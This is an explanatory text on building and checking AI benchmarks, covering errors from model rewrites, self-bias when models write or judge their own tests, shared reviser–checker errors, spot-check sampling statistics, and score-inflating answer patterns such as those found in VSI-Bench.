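Disguising the problems made them much harder. On problems with a known fast method, the average accuracy of twelve models fell from 86% with the original wording to 56% with the final version. On the others, it fell from 61% to 42%. An error rate of 4% is too small to explain these drops.

Rewriting questions until models fail tends to favour broken questions, because a model will usually fail a problem whose text no longer matches its tests. The final versions may well contain more errors than the average rewrite, so builders should review them separately instead of sampling evenly from all rounds.

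A faithful rewrite can also be hard for reasons unrelated to the skill being tested. Nearly half of the crashes in the models' programs came from malformed code, and another 27% from misreading the input format, which has little to do with choosing an algorithm. In the firm's benchmark, a reviser could make the dobutamine question harder by putting the bag's volume somewhere in a page of ward notes. This may be realistic, but the firm would then have to disclose that the score measures reading as well as arithmetic.

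For multiple-choice questions, the answer rule can supply many of the wrong options. The pharmacist's list of common mistakes already gives 0.2, 12 and 14,760 for the dobutamine question. The last is implausibly large, so the firm might ask a model for a replacement. If the model offers 14.76, which is the correct rate before rounding, the question has two defensible answers. A program that rejects any option within the scoring tolerance of the correct answer would catch this.

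Text options need a different check, in which a second model can judge each option separately, without seeing the others or the answer key. If the model accepts more than one option or none, the question goes to an expert. Questions with several right options need even more care. In *BenchBench* (Zheng, Luo and colleagues, 2026), language models wrote 16,669 questions in computer science, mathematics, medicine and reasoning about what other people think. Automatic checks rejected 6% of the questions with a single right option and 20% of those with several.

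### How a model can favour its own questions

A reviser may also end up as one of the models under test. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *SILENCER*, from the group that built BenchMaker, studied whether models do better on tests they wrote themselves. Tests differ in difficulty, so they used relative scores:

> relative score = model's accuracy ÷ average accuracy of a group of reference models
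>
> self-bias = relative score on the model's own test − relative score on a human-written test

If a model scores 66% on its own test and the reference models average 60%, its relative score is 1.10. If it matches their average on the human-written test, its relative score there is 1.00, so its self-bias is 0.10. Across seven models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, self-bias averaged 0.103 in mathematics and 0.058 in language understanding.

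To find the cause, Yuan and colleagues had each model supply only one part of the test at a time. When they needed new wording or answers, they used OpenAI's o3-mini instead of human writers.

| What the model supplied | Self-bias in mathematics | Self-bias in language understanding |
|---|---|---|
| Only the wording of human-written questions | 0.021 | 0.006 |
| Only the choice of questions | 0.025 | 0.008 |
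| Only the answer keys to human-written questions | 0.092 | 0.055 |

The answer keys account for 67% of the sum of the three effects in mathematics and 80% in language understanding. A model that makes a mistake while writing the key tends to repeat it while taking the test. The percentages are rough because the three effects add up to more than the self-bias of a complete test, but the order of the effects is clear.

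In a template benchmark, only the smallest of the three effects remains if the answer rule produces the key and the reviser just rewords the question. Letting the reviser correct answers too brings back the largest effect, so when its answer differs from the key, the reviser should report the difference to the template's author and leave the key unchanged.

Yuan and colleagues tested four remedies together. The models pooled their lists of topics, paraphrased one another's questions, and reconsidered their own answer keys after seeing the other models' answers. The builder then combined the tests from all the models, giving more weight to those whose results agreed with the combined result. Across all their experiments, average self-bias fell from 0.113 to 0.009, and the correlation between scores on the generated and human-written tests rose from 0.655 to 0.833. The method used about 30%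 more tokens.

Most of the reduction in self-bias came from combining the tests. In mathematics, the first three remedies lowered it only from 0.121 to 0.100, and pooling the questions then lowered it to 0.022. Dilution would produce about the same drop, since a model that contributes a fifth of the questions has an advantage on only that fifth. Reconsidering the answers raised the accuracy of the keys, as judged by o3-mini, from 87.7% to 89.2%, but slightly lowered it for Gemini 2.0 Flash. Pooling therefore hides the favouritism much more than it fixes the test, since roughly one key in ten was still wrong.

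### When every model ranks itself first

Yuan and colleagues report correlations, which don't show whether the favouritism changes which model ranks first. Xu, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) examined rankings directly in *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves*. They had three leading models of the time write texts in Bemba, Kurdish, Aymara and Luo, 200 in each language. All three models then translated every text into English, and the model that wrote each text scored its translations. The numbers below are average ranks, where 1 is best.

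| Writer and judge | First place | Second place | Third place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 2.5 Pro (1.22) | GPT-4.1 (1.53) | Claude Opus 4 (1.56) |
| GPT-4.1 | GPT-4.1 (1.22) | Gemini 2.5 Pro (1.51) | Claude Opus 4 (1.78) |
| Claude Opus 4 | Claude Opus 4 (1.12) | Gemini 2.5 Pro (1.46) | GPT-4.1 (1.51) |

Each model came first on its own test, including Claude Opus 4, which came last on the other two. Xu and colleagues then replaced the judge with a separate program that scores translations, so that each model only wrote the texts. The average advantage shrank from 0.37 of a rank to 0.15. Models therefore gained some advantage from writing the test, and a larger one when they also marked it.

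Repetition probably explains why models have an advantage in translating texts they wrote. In languages they handled poorly, the models reused a narrow set of phrases, and 22% of Gemini's texts in Aymara and Bemba were highly repetitive. A model seems to translate its own odd phrasing better than other models do. Xu and colleagues therefore propose generating four times as many texts as needed and keeping those least similar to the model's other texts. Compared with keeping the most similar texts, this removed Claude's advantage on texts it wrote and reduced the other two models' advantage by about a third.

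They also recommend writing tests in languages the models know well. When the source texts were in English, the advantage in translation largely disappeared. The pattern was less consistent on open-ended chat prompts, where Gemini's advantage was close to zero in English and large in Bemba, but GPT-4.1's was about 0.2 of a rank in both.

In *BenchBench*, the effect was small and sometimes reversed. On English computer science questions, OpenAI's models scored 2.6 points higher on questions from their own family than on other questions, while Claude scored 9 points lower. Zheng and colleagues point out that a family may write harder questions, which would hide any favouritism. They also removed questions whose answer keys a separate judge thought wrong, and wrong keys were the main source of self-bias in Yuan and colleagues' experiments.

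The reviser should not be one of the models the firm wants to compare, and preferably not closely related to one. If that is impossible, the firm can divide the rewording among several models and report each model's score separately for the questions it reworded and for the rest.

### Errors that the reviser and checker share

A second model is useful as a checker only to the extent that its mistakes differ from the reviser's. Suppose a reviser damages 80 of the firm's 2,000 questions, and the checker normally catches 90% of errors. If the two models' mistakes are unrelated, eight damaged questions get through. But if 40 of the 80 come from a tendency both models share, such as treating "per kilogram" as unnecessary, the checker misses all 40 plus four of the others, so 44 get through.

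Models from one family are especially likely to share such tendencies because their developer trains them on similar data with similar methods. The self-bias results show the extreme case, in which a single model writes the answer key and then repeats its own errors. Two models from one family should share fewer errors than that, but more than two fully independent models would, though none of these studies measures how many.

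Having a model solve the revised question without seeing the key doesn't always expose an error. With "per kilogram" missing, the right answer to the dobutamine question is 0.2 mL per hour. But the question gives a weight of 82 kg, and doctors usually prescribe the drug by weight, so a model that has learned this convention will fill in the missing words and answer 14.8. This matches the key, so the damaged question passes. Recomputing the key from the original slot values also gives 14.8, because that calculation doesn't use the revised text.

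A text search for "micrograms per kilogram per minute" would catch the error. For conditions that a program can't search for, the builder can ask the blind solver to list every fact it had to assume. The list won't be complete, but asking for it prompts the solver to look for missing information instead of filling it in without saying so.

To choose a checker, the builder can test it and the reviser on a few hundred questions with trusted keys. If they often give the same wrong answer to the questions both miss, they are a bad pair. A model from another company is a sensible default, but it can still miss errors. The 20 unfaithful programming problems had all passed a verifier from a different company, and an internist corrected a quarter of the cardiology questions mentioned earlier after an automatic verifier had checked them.

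### What filtering removes

Filtering can't introduce an error into a question, as rewriting can, but it can still change what the whole benchmark measures. In *BenchBench*, programs first checked the format of each question. Ten or more models then answered it, and a judge model reviewed the question, the answer key and some of the answers to check for ambiguity or a wrong key. About 11% of the questions failed.

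Zheng and colleagues also measured each remaining question's *discrimination*, the correlation between getting that question right and doing well on the rest of the test. A question with high discrimination separates strong models from weak ones.

| Model that wrote the questions | Rejected questions | Average discrimination of the rest |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 3.5% | 0.301 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 5.0% | 0.205 |
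| DeepSeek Chat | 7.8% | 0.213 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 10.9% | 0.241 |
| Doubao Seed 1.6 Flash | 12.6% | 0.209 |
| Qwen3-Next 80B | 14.1% | 0.189 |

Models that had more questions rejected tended to write questions with lower discrimination (correlation about −0.62). Zheng and colleagues suggest that many of the apparently hard tests were hard because of ambiguity and errors. This makes sense, since a model that makes many detectable errors probably makes undetected ones too, and a wrong answer key penalises models that answer correctly. But the correlation is based on only six models, and without GPT-5 mini it falls to about −0.15.

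The checks removed 4% of the questions that their writers had labelled easiest and 20% of those labelled hardest. Some of this difference is surely justified, because hard questions are more difficult to write correctly. But a judge is also more likely to reject a correct question that it can't solve itself, especially when the other models' answers disagree with the answer key. Two people read 146 of the questions and found fatal flaws in five, but this sample is too small to show how many rejections were mistaken.

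Suppose 1,700 of the firm's questions are ordinary, 200 are hard but correct, and 100 have wrong answer keys. The firm deletes every question on which most of five models disagree with the key. This might remove 90 of the questions with wrong keys, 120 of the hard ones and 20 of the ordinary ones. The share of wrong keys falls from 5% to 0.6%. But the share of hard questions also falls, from 10% to 4.5%, and a new model that could have answered the 120 deleted hard questions gets no credit for that ability.

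The ten wrong keys that survive are also the most harmful kind, because most of the models match them.

Requiring another model to solve each rewrite, as Sayeedi and colleagues did, has a similar drawback, because it excludes correct questions that the model can't solve. As with suspicious answer keys, the builder should use disagreement only to choose which questions an expert reads first. In a template benchmark, the builder should also check which slot values appear in the rejected questions. If the models often fail on questions with very low body weights, a filter could remove most of a template's questions about children.

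### Valid questions that are too easy

Questions can become easier even when no filter is applied to them. Gill, Ravichander and Marasović (2025), in *What Has Been Lost with Synthetic Evaluation?*, used GPT-4 Turbo to recreate two reading tests written by people. CondaQA tests whether readers understand what follows from a negative statement, and DROP requires them to count, add or compare quantities in a passage. After the prompts had been revised several times, one of the researchers judged 73% of the new CondaQA questions and 89% of the new DROP questions valid. Sixteen language researchers compared the new questions with the originals and generally thought the new ones followed the guidelines at least as well.

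Gill and colleagues then tested five models on the valid questions. On DROP, all five scored 17 to 24 points higher on the generated questions than on the human-written ones. On CondaQA, the gain ranged from almost nothing to 14 points, and GPT-4o moved from last place to first. The question sets were small, so some of the change in ranking may be due to chance, but the gap on DROP is too large and consistent to be explained that way.

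The comparison is slightly biased against the generated questions. The people who wrote DROP's questions had to find ones that an older model got wrong, while GPT-4 Turbo did not have to meet this requirement. Gill and colleagues also kept a generated question only if at least two of three people agreed on its answer, which may have removed some of the harder ones. Still, most benchmark builders will use similar instructions and filters, so they can expect a similar result. The prompts broke the writing into small steps with a check after each, which made the questions valid but may also have made them simple.

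A reviser can make a question easier even though it can't remove a step from the pharmacist's answer rule. It might convert 0.5 g to 500 mg, delete an irrelevant blood pressure reading, or list the values in the order in which the formula uses them. Each change makes the question clearer and leaves the answer key correct, so the question will pass every check for errors.

The firm can detect this by giving several models the same 200 questions before and after revision. If all the scores rise, the reviser has probably made the questions easier. If only one model's score changes, the new wording may suit or hinder that model. When GPT-4o paraphrased questions in *Brittlebench*, Claude Opus 4.5 stayed within half a point of its original score, while GPT-5, running with minimal reasoning, lost about 5 points. Claude's lead over GPT-5 grew from 4.7 points to as much as 10, although the experts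 had rated nearly all the paraphrases good or excellent.

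## Checking a sample by hand

A reviser and an automatic checker can share a blind spot, so people still need to read some of the finished questions. How much their reading proves depends on how the builder picks the questions and how many errors the readers notice. A sound spot check has six steps:

1. Define an error, and set the highest error rate the benchmark can tolerate.
2. Write down a rule for choosing the sample, and follow it.
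3. Have two people answer each question before they see the key.
4. Have a third person settle any disagreement.
5. Trace each error to its template, and repair every question with the same fault.
6. Check a fresh sample.

The tolerable rate of wrong keys depends on what the scores are for. Suppose the hospital-software firm wants to rank two models correctly when their true accuracies differ by three points, and the worse model matches wrong keys 40 points more often. By the earlier formula, the ranking reverses once more than 0.03 ÷ 0.43, or about 7%, of the keys are wrong. The firm should aim well below that. It might accept 1% and refuse to release the benchmark at 5%.

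Reviewers also have to decide what counts as an error. A sensible definition is any fault that could make the scoring program reject a correct answer or accept a wrong one. They can record typos and clumsy wording separately.

### What a clean sample proves

Suppose reviewers read 200 of the firm's 2,000 questions, chosen at random, and find nothing wrong. Each faulty question had a 90% chance of staying out of the sample. If the benchmark has *D* faulty questions, the chance that they all stayed out is roughly 0.9 to the power *D*, which falls to 5% when *D* is 28. So if more than 28 questions (1.4%) were faulty, a clean sample would turn up less than one time in 20. This is the *95% upper bound* on the error rate. For a clean sample of *n* questions, a good shortcut is

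> upper bound ≈ 3 ÷ *n*

which gives 1.5% here.

When reviewers find errors, the builder needs a *confidence interval* for the error rate, a range calculated so that 95% of such ranges would contain the true rate over many repeated samples. Klie, Haladjian and colleagues (2024), in *On Efficient and Statistical Quality Estimation for Data Annotation*, found that few projects reported an error rate, and those that did gave a single figure without a range. They calculate that with 1,000 items and a true error rate of 5%, the margin is about 4 percentage points either way for a sample of 100 and still 2.75 for a sample of 200.

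The usual textbook formula, based on √(*p*(1 − *p*) ÷ *n*), works badly for rates this low. If the sample contains no errors, it gives 0% ± 0%, which wrongly implies that the whole benchmark is certain to be free of errors. Klie and colleagues recommend an exact interval instead, which uses the actual probabilities of drawing each number of faulty items, and provide software to compute it.

A benchmark can have a serious local fault even when the upper bound is 1.5%. Suppose the database lists the wrong strength for one rarely used drug, and ten questions mention it. A sample of 200 would miss all ten about 35% of the time. They make up only 0.5% of the benchmark, so they barely affect the overall score, but they make the benchmark useless for judging how a model handles that drug. Topic scores have the same weakness. The sample would include about 20 of the 200 tablet questions, and even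 if all 20 were fine, up to 13% of the tablet questions could still be wrong.

Klie and colleagues assume that errors are independent, which template errors plainly are not. This does not matter much for a simple random sample, because the draw is random however the errors are arranged. The bound therefore holds for these 2,000 questions. It also applies to new questions drawn from the same 40 templates, but not to questions from new templates.

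The assumption matters a lot if the firm reads whole templates. Reading all 50 questions from each of four templates also makes 200 checks. But if three of the 40 templates are bad, with 150 faulty questions between them, the firm will miss all three 72% of the time. With a random sample of 200 questions, it would almost never miss all three.

### Accepting or rejecting a benchmark

Often a builder only needs to know whether the error rate is low enough. *Acceptance sampling*, which the US military once used to check equipment on delivery, is a way to test this. The builder sets an acceptable error rate and an unacceptable one, and decides how often they are willing to reject a good batch or accept a bad one. These choices determine how many items to inspect and how many errors to allow.

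One workable plan is for the firm to read 200 random questions and accept the benchmark if no more than five are wrong. A benchmark with 1% of its questions wrong would fail this test about 1% of the time, and one with 5% wrong would pass about 5% of the time. The second figure is not the chance that an accepted benchmark is bad, because that also depends on how often the firm produces bad ones.

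If the limit were zero errors, a benchmark with a 1% error rate, which the firm considers acceptable, would fail 88% of the time. The firm repairs every error it finds, and the five-error limit only determines whether the rest of the benchmark needs to go back to its authors.

Inspectors can save effort by stopping early. If they find a sixth error after 60 questions, the benchmark has already failed. *Sequential sampling* extends this by deciding after every item whether to accept, reject or continue. Klie and colleagues simulated it on CoNLL 2003, a set of sentences with labelled names, in which 6.4% of the sentences contain an error. They set the acceptable error rate at 2% and the unacceptable rate at 5%. Sequential sampling with a cut-off needed about 98 sentences on average, compared with 278 for a single sample of fixed size. Estimating the error rate with a confidence interval took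 at least 288 sentences.

The reduction in checking is smaller when the true error rate lies between the two limits. On IMDB, a set of film reviews with a 2% error rate, the stricter limits of 1% and 3% meant checking 462 reviews on average instead of 682, and the results were inconclusive.

The number of errors can also be misleading for a template benchmark. One entirely wrong template puts about five faulty questions into a sample of 200, so a single mistake can account for all the errors the sample is allowed. The firm should therefore count separate causes as well as faulty questions, because five errors with one cause need only one repair, whereas five unrelated errors suggest that many more remain.

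### Which questions to read

The firm could draw its 200 questions at random from the whole benchmark, draw five at random from each template, or pick the ones most likely to be wrong. The table gives the chance that each sample includes at least one faulty question.

| Sample of 200 | All 50 questions from one template are wrong | Ten of one template's 50 questions are wrong | Gives an overall error rate? |
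|---|---|---|---|
| Simple random | 99.5% | 65% | Yes |
| Five from each template | 100% | 69% | Yes |
| Risk-based | Depends on the rule for choosing | Certain if the rule includes every slot value, otherwise unknown | No |

Sampling from each template should be the default, because it is at least as good as simple random sampling in both cases and takes no more work. But it is only slightly better at finding a rare slot value. Reading ten questions per template, as Mirzadeh and colleagues did for GSM-Symbolic, would raise the chance of finding one from 69% to 92%, but the firm would have to read 400 questions.

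Reviewers can find rare faults in less time by checking a risk-based sample. The firm can include the lowest and highest value of every slot, each entry in every list, and the questions on which strong models' answers differ from the key. The share of faulty questions in such a sample will be much higher than in the whole benchmark, so Klie and colleagues recommend random sampling for estimating quality.

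The best use of 200 checks is probably a mixture, such as three random questions from each template, 120 in all, and 80 risky ones. If the 120 random questions contain no errors, the upper bound on the error rate is about 2.5%, compared with 1.5% if all 200 were random and error-free. The higher bound seems worth accepting for a much better chance of finding the wrongly listed drug.

A builder can combine both kinds of sample into one estimate by weighting each group according to its true size. *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* gives an example from checking a model's answers rather than benchmark questions. One model had accepted 300 claims as consistent with the guidelines, and another disputed 11 of them. An internist judged the 11 disputed claims and a random 89 of the others, without seeing either model's verdict, and found 3 of the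 disputed claims and 2 of the others wrong.

Pooling the two groups would give an error rate of 5%. But disputed claims were 11% of what the internist read and less than 4% of the 300. Weighting each group by its real share gives

> (289 ÷ 300) × (2 ÷ 89) + (11 ÷ 300) × (3 ÷ 11) ≈ 3.2%

with a 95% interval from 0.7% to 6.7%. The disputed claims were wrong about 12 times as often as the others, so disagreement between two models was a good guide to where the expert should look. However, two of the five errors were in claims that both models had accepted, and reading only the disputed claims would have missed them.

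### How many errors reviewers miss

All these calculations assume that a reviewer who reads a faulty question notices the fault. If reviewers notice only 60% of faults, a clean sample of 200 is weaker evidence, and the upper bound becomes

> 1.5% ÷ 0.6 = 2.5%

The chance of missing all ten questions about the wrongly listed drug rises from 35% to 54%.

The firm can measure this share by planting errors. It takes 20 correct questions, adds a realistic error to each (a deleted "per kilogram", a key without the factor of 60, a capsule strength that doesn't exist), and mixes them into the reviewers' pile. If the reviewers catch 12, the estimate is 60%. With only 20 planted errors, the true share could be from about 36% to 81%, which puts the upper bound between 1.9% and 4.2%. The firm must keep a list of the planted questions so that it can remove them before release.

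A second reviewer can catch errors that the first misses. If each independently notices 60% of errors, together they will notice 84%, which lowers the upper bound to 1.8%. The gain is smaller if the two reviewers share mistakes, as a reviser and its checker do. The firm should also divide each template's questions among several reviewers, because someone who misunderstands the template will probably make the same mistake on all five questions.

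### What happens when reviewers see a suggestion

Reviewers also miss errors because they have already seen an answer. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) measured how strongly people lean towards a model's suggestions. They recruited 410 online workers to label quotes from community conversations. In the main experiment, the quotes came from discussions in New York about health and Covid vaccines, and workers chose from 20 labels, such as "family and friends" or "not wanting to get the virus". Five people labelled each of 200 quotes, and a label counted if at least three of them chose it.

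One group of workers worked unaided. Other groups saw GPT-4's suggested labels as a plain list, a list marked as coming from AI, or highlighted options. The majority in the unaided group chose 40% of the labels GPT-4 would have suggested, compared with 81% to 87% in the groups that saw suggestions, depending on how the suggestions were presented.

The shift made the model look better. Schroeder and colleagues scored GPT-4's labels against the workers' labels using F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that penalises missing and extra labels. The same GPT-4 labels scored 0.47 against those of people who had worked unaided and 0.79 against those of people who had seen GPT-4's suggestions as a plain list. The score of Llama 3.1 70B, an open model, rose from 0.44 to 0.79 when the workers had seen its suggestions.

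The suggestions also changed what a researcher would conclude about the conversations. People working alone found that 4 of the 200 quotes mentioned basing vaccine decisions on data, while people who had seen GPT-4's list found 19.

Carelessness doesn't seem to explain the result. Workers failed 11.6% of simple comprehension questions overall, and that rate did not change significantly when they saw suggestions. They reported more confidence in their work with suggestions. They also took longer, spending 66 to 79 seconds per quote with GPT-4's suggestions and 54 without, although part of the difference may come from an extra question about how helpful the suggestions were.

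This effect would probably have the same direction for a drug-dose question, but not the same size. Whether a speaker is expressing "resilience" or "stress" is partly a matter of judgement, and the workers agreed only weakly to moderately even before they saw any suggestions, so someone who moves to GPT-4's reading of a quote may not be making a mistake. A pump rate, by contrast, has a right answer, and a pharmacist who does the calculation can be certain that 0.2 is wrong. Schroeder and colleagues also tested online workers, and specialists may be more willing to reject a bad suggestion.

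The risk is greater when a key looks plausible and takes effort to check. Agreeing that a value appears in a long patient record is easier than searching the record again, which may be why reviewers of MedCalc-Bench approved an impossible albumin level. Questions with an unstated convention, such as whether to use actual or ideal body weight, resemble the subjective labels more closely. A reviewer who would have chosen ideal weight may accept a key based on actual weight as reasonable and not notice that the question has two answers.

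The experiment also matters for choosing what reviewers see. If the firm shows them answers from a model it later tests, any errors they let through will match that model's answers and raise its score.

### Approving a key and answering blind

In an approval check, the reviewer sees the question and its answer key together and decides whether they are acceptable. Fu, Wang and colleagues (2026) used this method in *MedBenchAgent* to check a breast-image benchmark that a system of language models and fixed code had built from existing clinical annotations. They drew 1,000 of its 16,248 finished questions at random, compared each one with its key, the source annotation and the task's specification, and passed 994.

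The review is good evidence that the questions matched the annotations, but much weaker evidence that the answer keys were right, because a key copied correctly from a wrong annotation would pass. Fu and colleagues do not list the images among the materials for the review.

In a *blind* check, reviewers answer each question before seeing the answer key. Li, Su and colleagues (2026) did this for every question in *SpaceCast-Bench*, a test of spatial reasoning. The questions come from templates, such as one about where an object would be after another object moves. A program computes the answer keys from three-dimensional scans of rooms and discards cases too close to call. At least two reviewers then answered each question from the same images and text that a model would receive, without seeing the computed key or each other's answers. When they disagreed, a third reviewer also answered blind,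 and could look at the geometry behind the key only afterwards.

Agreement between reviewers is not enough to show that the answer key is correct. On questions with one right answer, the two reviewers gave the same answer 98.9% of the time. They disagreed on about 77 questions in total, including disputes about whether a question was answerable and disagreements on the small set of questions with several right answers. The review led to 157 corrected keys, so at least 80 of the corrections must concern questions where the reviewers agreed with each other but not with the program. If the reviewers had seen the key first, they might have accepted some of the program's wrong answers.

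A blind answer that differs from the key may itself be wrong. People who took the finished SpaceCast-Bench as a test averaged 87.2%, so even careful people make mistakes on it. The firm's third pharmacist should also answer the disputed question blind, then compare everyone's working. If two competent pharmacists reach different answers by reasonable methods, the question is ambiguous, even if the third agrees with the key.

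Blind answering also leaves some faults undetected. A reviewer might get 14.8, matching the key, without seeing that the reference reasoning has a wrong unit or that another option is also defensible. The best procedure is to answer blind first and then inspect the item with its key. For SoMBench, a social reasoning test in *ZenGen* (2026), reviewers first checked that the scenario made sense, then answered the questions without the key, and then inspected the key, options and rationale together. The firm's software should lock each reviewer's answer before revealing the key, so that nobody can change it afterwards.

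The cost is modest. At three minutes a question, two pharmacists would need about ten hours each for a sample of 200.

### From one error to its template

For every confirmed error, the firm should find out whether it came from the template, a slot value, the answer rule or the revision. It can then search the whole benchmark for other questions with the same origin. Four of the six failures that Fu and colleagues found had the same cause. The questions required an assessment category, a standard rating of how suspicious a breast image looks, but the answer options were types of abnormality. If that rate of four in 1,000 sampled questions holds, the full benchmark contains about 65 such questions, and correcting only the four would leave the rest.

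Suppose the firm's reviewers find three errors in their 200 questions. One comes from an answer rule that is wrong for all 50 questions of its template, one from the drug listed with the wrong strength, and one from a rewrite that dropped a condition. Fixing the rule and the strength corrects 60 questions. The dropped condition is the most worrying error because the firm can't find similar errors by searching for a template or slot value, and may have to check the reviser's other work more closely.

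After the repairs, the firm can no longer use the original sample to estimate the error rate. People read those questions and fixed their errors, while the other 1,800 received only the repairs that the sample suggested. The firm therefore needs a new random sample from the questions nobody has read.

The firm should also not keep drawing new samples just to get one without errors. If the error rate stays at 1%, each sample of 200 has a 12% chance of containing no errors, so five tries would give the firm a nearly even chance of getting a clean sample by luck. A new sample is informative only if the firm has fixed the causes of the earlier errors, and the firm should report the results of every round.

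### Why human reviews give such different rates

Reported results of human review vary widely, which could make some builders look far more careless than others. In *Skill Generation Pipelines for LLM Agents*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) kept barely a quarter of the tasks they inspected for SkillGenBench, which tests whether models can turn software and documents into reusable instructions. The table compares this review with three others. In all four, people read every item after automatic checks had run.

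| Review | Items read | Result | What the result counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* | 160 questions | 40 corrected (25%) | Any correction by one internist |
| Zhou and colleagues | 678 candidate tasks | 187 kept (28%) | Tasks that met all five criteria |
| *ZenGen* (SoMBench) | 3,484 questions | 3,034 kept at first (87%) | Questions that needed no further work |
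| Li and colleagues (SpaceCast-Bench) | 3,898 questions | 157 keys corrected (4%) | Wrong keys only |

Reviewers turned down 72% of SkillGenBench's candidates, but some of those tasks may have been correct. The five criteria included moderate difficulty and tests that cover unusual inputs, so reviewers could turn down a correct task for being too easy. Zhou and colleagues sent repairable tasks back for revision and discarded the rest.

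The cardiology figure depends on the standards of one internist, who approved 20 of the first 32 questions sent for review. The questions call for answers of six or seven sentences, so correcting one is different from replacing a wrong number in an answer key. The earlier automatic checks looked for missing information, hints that gave away the answer, and figures that didn't match the source, but they could not determine whether a case made clinical sense.

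Even within a single review, the error rate can depend on what counts as an error. Li and colleagues corrected 157 keys, rewrote 143 questions or sets of options, and removed 36 questions. Since 38 questions needed both a new key and a rewrite, reviewers changed or removed 298 in total, or 7.6%, which is nearly twice the rate of wrong keys.

These rates also describe the drafts, not the released benchmarks. SoMBench's reviewers sent back 450 questions, and the builders discarded three and revised the other 447, so the 13% that failed at first doesn't tell us how many errors remain. A high correction rate may even be a good sign if it means the reviewers were strict. To learn the error rate of the released version, someone would have to check a fresh sample of it.

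Fu and colleagues' 0.6% describes finished questions, but it comes from an approval check in which reviewers assumed the annotations were correct. Wang (2026) reports an even lower figure, 0.24%, for *MIRROR*, a benchmark of whether models know their own limits. This was one genuine error in an audit of 420 items, but the audit covered only whether the scoring program had labelled the models' responses correctly. The answer keys for the 5,000 underlying questions came from language models, and a question was kept if at least two of three models gave the same answer. Wang warns users that some of those keys may be wrong.

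## Testing for patterns that inflate scores

A benchmark can pass a strict spot check even if its answers are easy to guess. Suppose the firm makes its pump-rate questions multiple choice and uses the pharmacist's three common mistakes as the wrong options. The options for the dobutamine question are then 0.2, 12, 14.8 (the correct answer) and 14,760 mL per hour. The largest option comes from treating milligrams as micrograms, so it is 1,000 times the correct rate in all 50 questions. A model can therefore find the answer without seeing the question, by dividing the largest option by 1,000 and picking the option closest to the result.

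Reviewers who check the questions one at a time have no reason to object, because every question is clear and every key is correct. The fault is a pattern that the 50 questions share. Someone who saw five of them side by side might notice it, but few reviewers checking a dose would also look for a relationship between the options.

### How patterns get in

The simplest artefact is an uneven spread of answers. If the firm asks whether a prescribed rate is right, and takes the rates from real prescriptions, the correct answer will usually be "yes". A model that always outputs "yes" might then score 90%.

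An option's length can reveal that it is correct, because writers tend to add qualifications to the correct option to make it defensible. Its position can also reveal this if the program puts the correct option in the same place too often, and so can its value, as in the pump-rate example.

Slot values can inflate scores when they predict the answer. Suppose a template asks whether a dose is above the maximum for the drug, and the program draws doses from 2 to 10 for every drug. If one drug has a maximum of 20, the answer for that drug is always "no", and a model can get it right from the drug's name alone. Brown, Yang and colleagues (2025, later revised), in *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"*, found a similar pattern in CV-Bench, a template-based test of image understanding, in questions that ask which of two objects is closer to the camera. Books are the closer object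 in 60 of the 64 questions that mention them, and a bookcase is the closer object in none of the 42 that mention one.

Any training data made from the same templates also contains these patterns, so a developer acting in good faith can teach them to a model without seeing a test question.

### VSI-Bench

VSI-Bench shows that careful builders can miss such patterns. *Thinking in Space* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2024) introduced it to test whether models can remember and reason about a room after watching a video of it. The benchmark has just over 5,000 questions about 288 videos, which come from three public collections that include three-dimensional scans and labelled objects. Templates such as "How many {category}(s) are in this room?" supplied the questions for seven of the eight tasks, and people wrote the routes for the eighth.

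Yang and colleagues took many of the precautions described so far. Their program discarded close calls, such as questions about the nearest object where two options were within 15 or 30 cm of each other. They limited the number of questions per room and spread the correct answers evenly across the option letters. Reviewers answered the questions without seeing the answer keys. When a reviewer flagged a problem, the team corrected the data, template or rule that caused it. They repeated the whole process several times.

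Even so, Brown and colleagues later reported that more than half of the counting answers are "2". One cause is a rule that excluded any object appearing only once in a room, which made 2 the lowest possible answer. The scoring increases the benefit of always answering "2". Yang and colleagues score a numerical answer by how many of ten tolerances it meets, from 5% to 50%, so a model that always says "2" gets full marks when the answer is 2 and 40% when the answer is 3.

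Other patterns depend on the object. Dishwashers hardly vary in size, so a model can answer a question about a dishwasher's size without watching the video. In questions about the order in which objects appear, some objects tend to come at particular positions in the sequence.

The blind review was unlikely to find these patterns. A reviewer who counts two chairs and answers "2" confirms that the answer key is correct. Reviewers also had the video, so they never learned how well they could have done without it.

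Yang and colleagues published one useful check, the score a model would get by always giving the most common answer for each task. This *frequency baseline* was 34%, and seven of the 12 open models they tested scored lower. Every template benchmark should report one, since it is trivial to compute. But it doesn't detect patterns that depend on the slot values, such as the usual size of each kind of object.

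Some of these patterns are true of the world. Most dishwashers are about the same size, and a person would use that fact too. Whether such a pattern is a fault depends on what the score is supposed to show. If it is supposed to show that a model can estimate sizes in ordinary homes by any means, knowing the usual size is part of the skill. But VSI-Bench is meant to measure what a model understands from the video, and a question that can be answered without the video can't measure that. Brown and colleagues therefore treat any pattern that makes the video unnecessary as a fault, whatever its source.

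### What a model knows and what it can learn

A model can answer without the video for two reasons. It may already know the usual height of a refrigerator, or it may pick up a pattern in the test, such as "2" often being the correct answer. Balancing the answers addresses the pattern, but the builder needs questions about things that vary to keep models from relying on general knowledge.

The usual way to look for patterns that inflate scores is a *partial-input test*, which scores a model that sees only part of each question. *CausalSpatial* (2026), a test of reasoning about objects in pictures, uses one version without the picture, one without the question text, and one with only the answer options. In a fourth version, a general description of the question type replaces the specific question.

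In *CausalSpatial*, accuracy fell from roughly 45–52% to 9–35% when models received only the text or only the picture. When they received only the options or the general description, they chose "Not Sure" 65% to 97% of the time and scored well below chance. *CausalSpatial* concludes that models do not exploit a bias in the answers. That seems too strong, since the models might have beaten chance if they had guessed instead of choosing "Not Sure". The test would be more informative without that option.

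Other models readily guess when the images are removed. *Chain-of-Thought Degrades Visual Spatial Reasoning Capabilities of Multimodal LLMs* (2026) reports that GThinker, a model trained to reason about images, scored 44% on spatial questions without the images, well above chance. Models in that study also described visual details they could not have seen.

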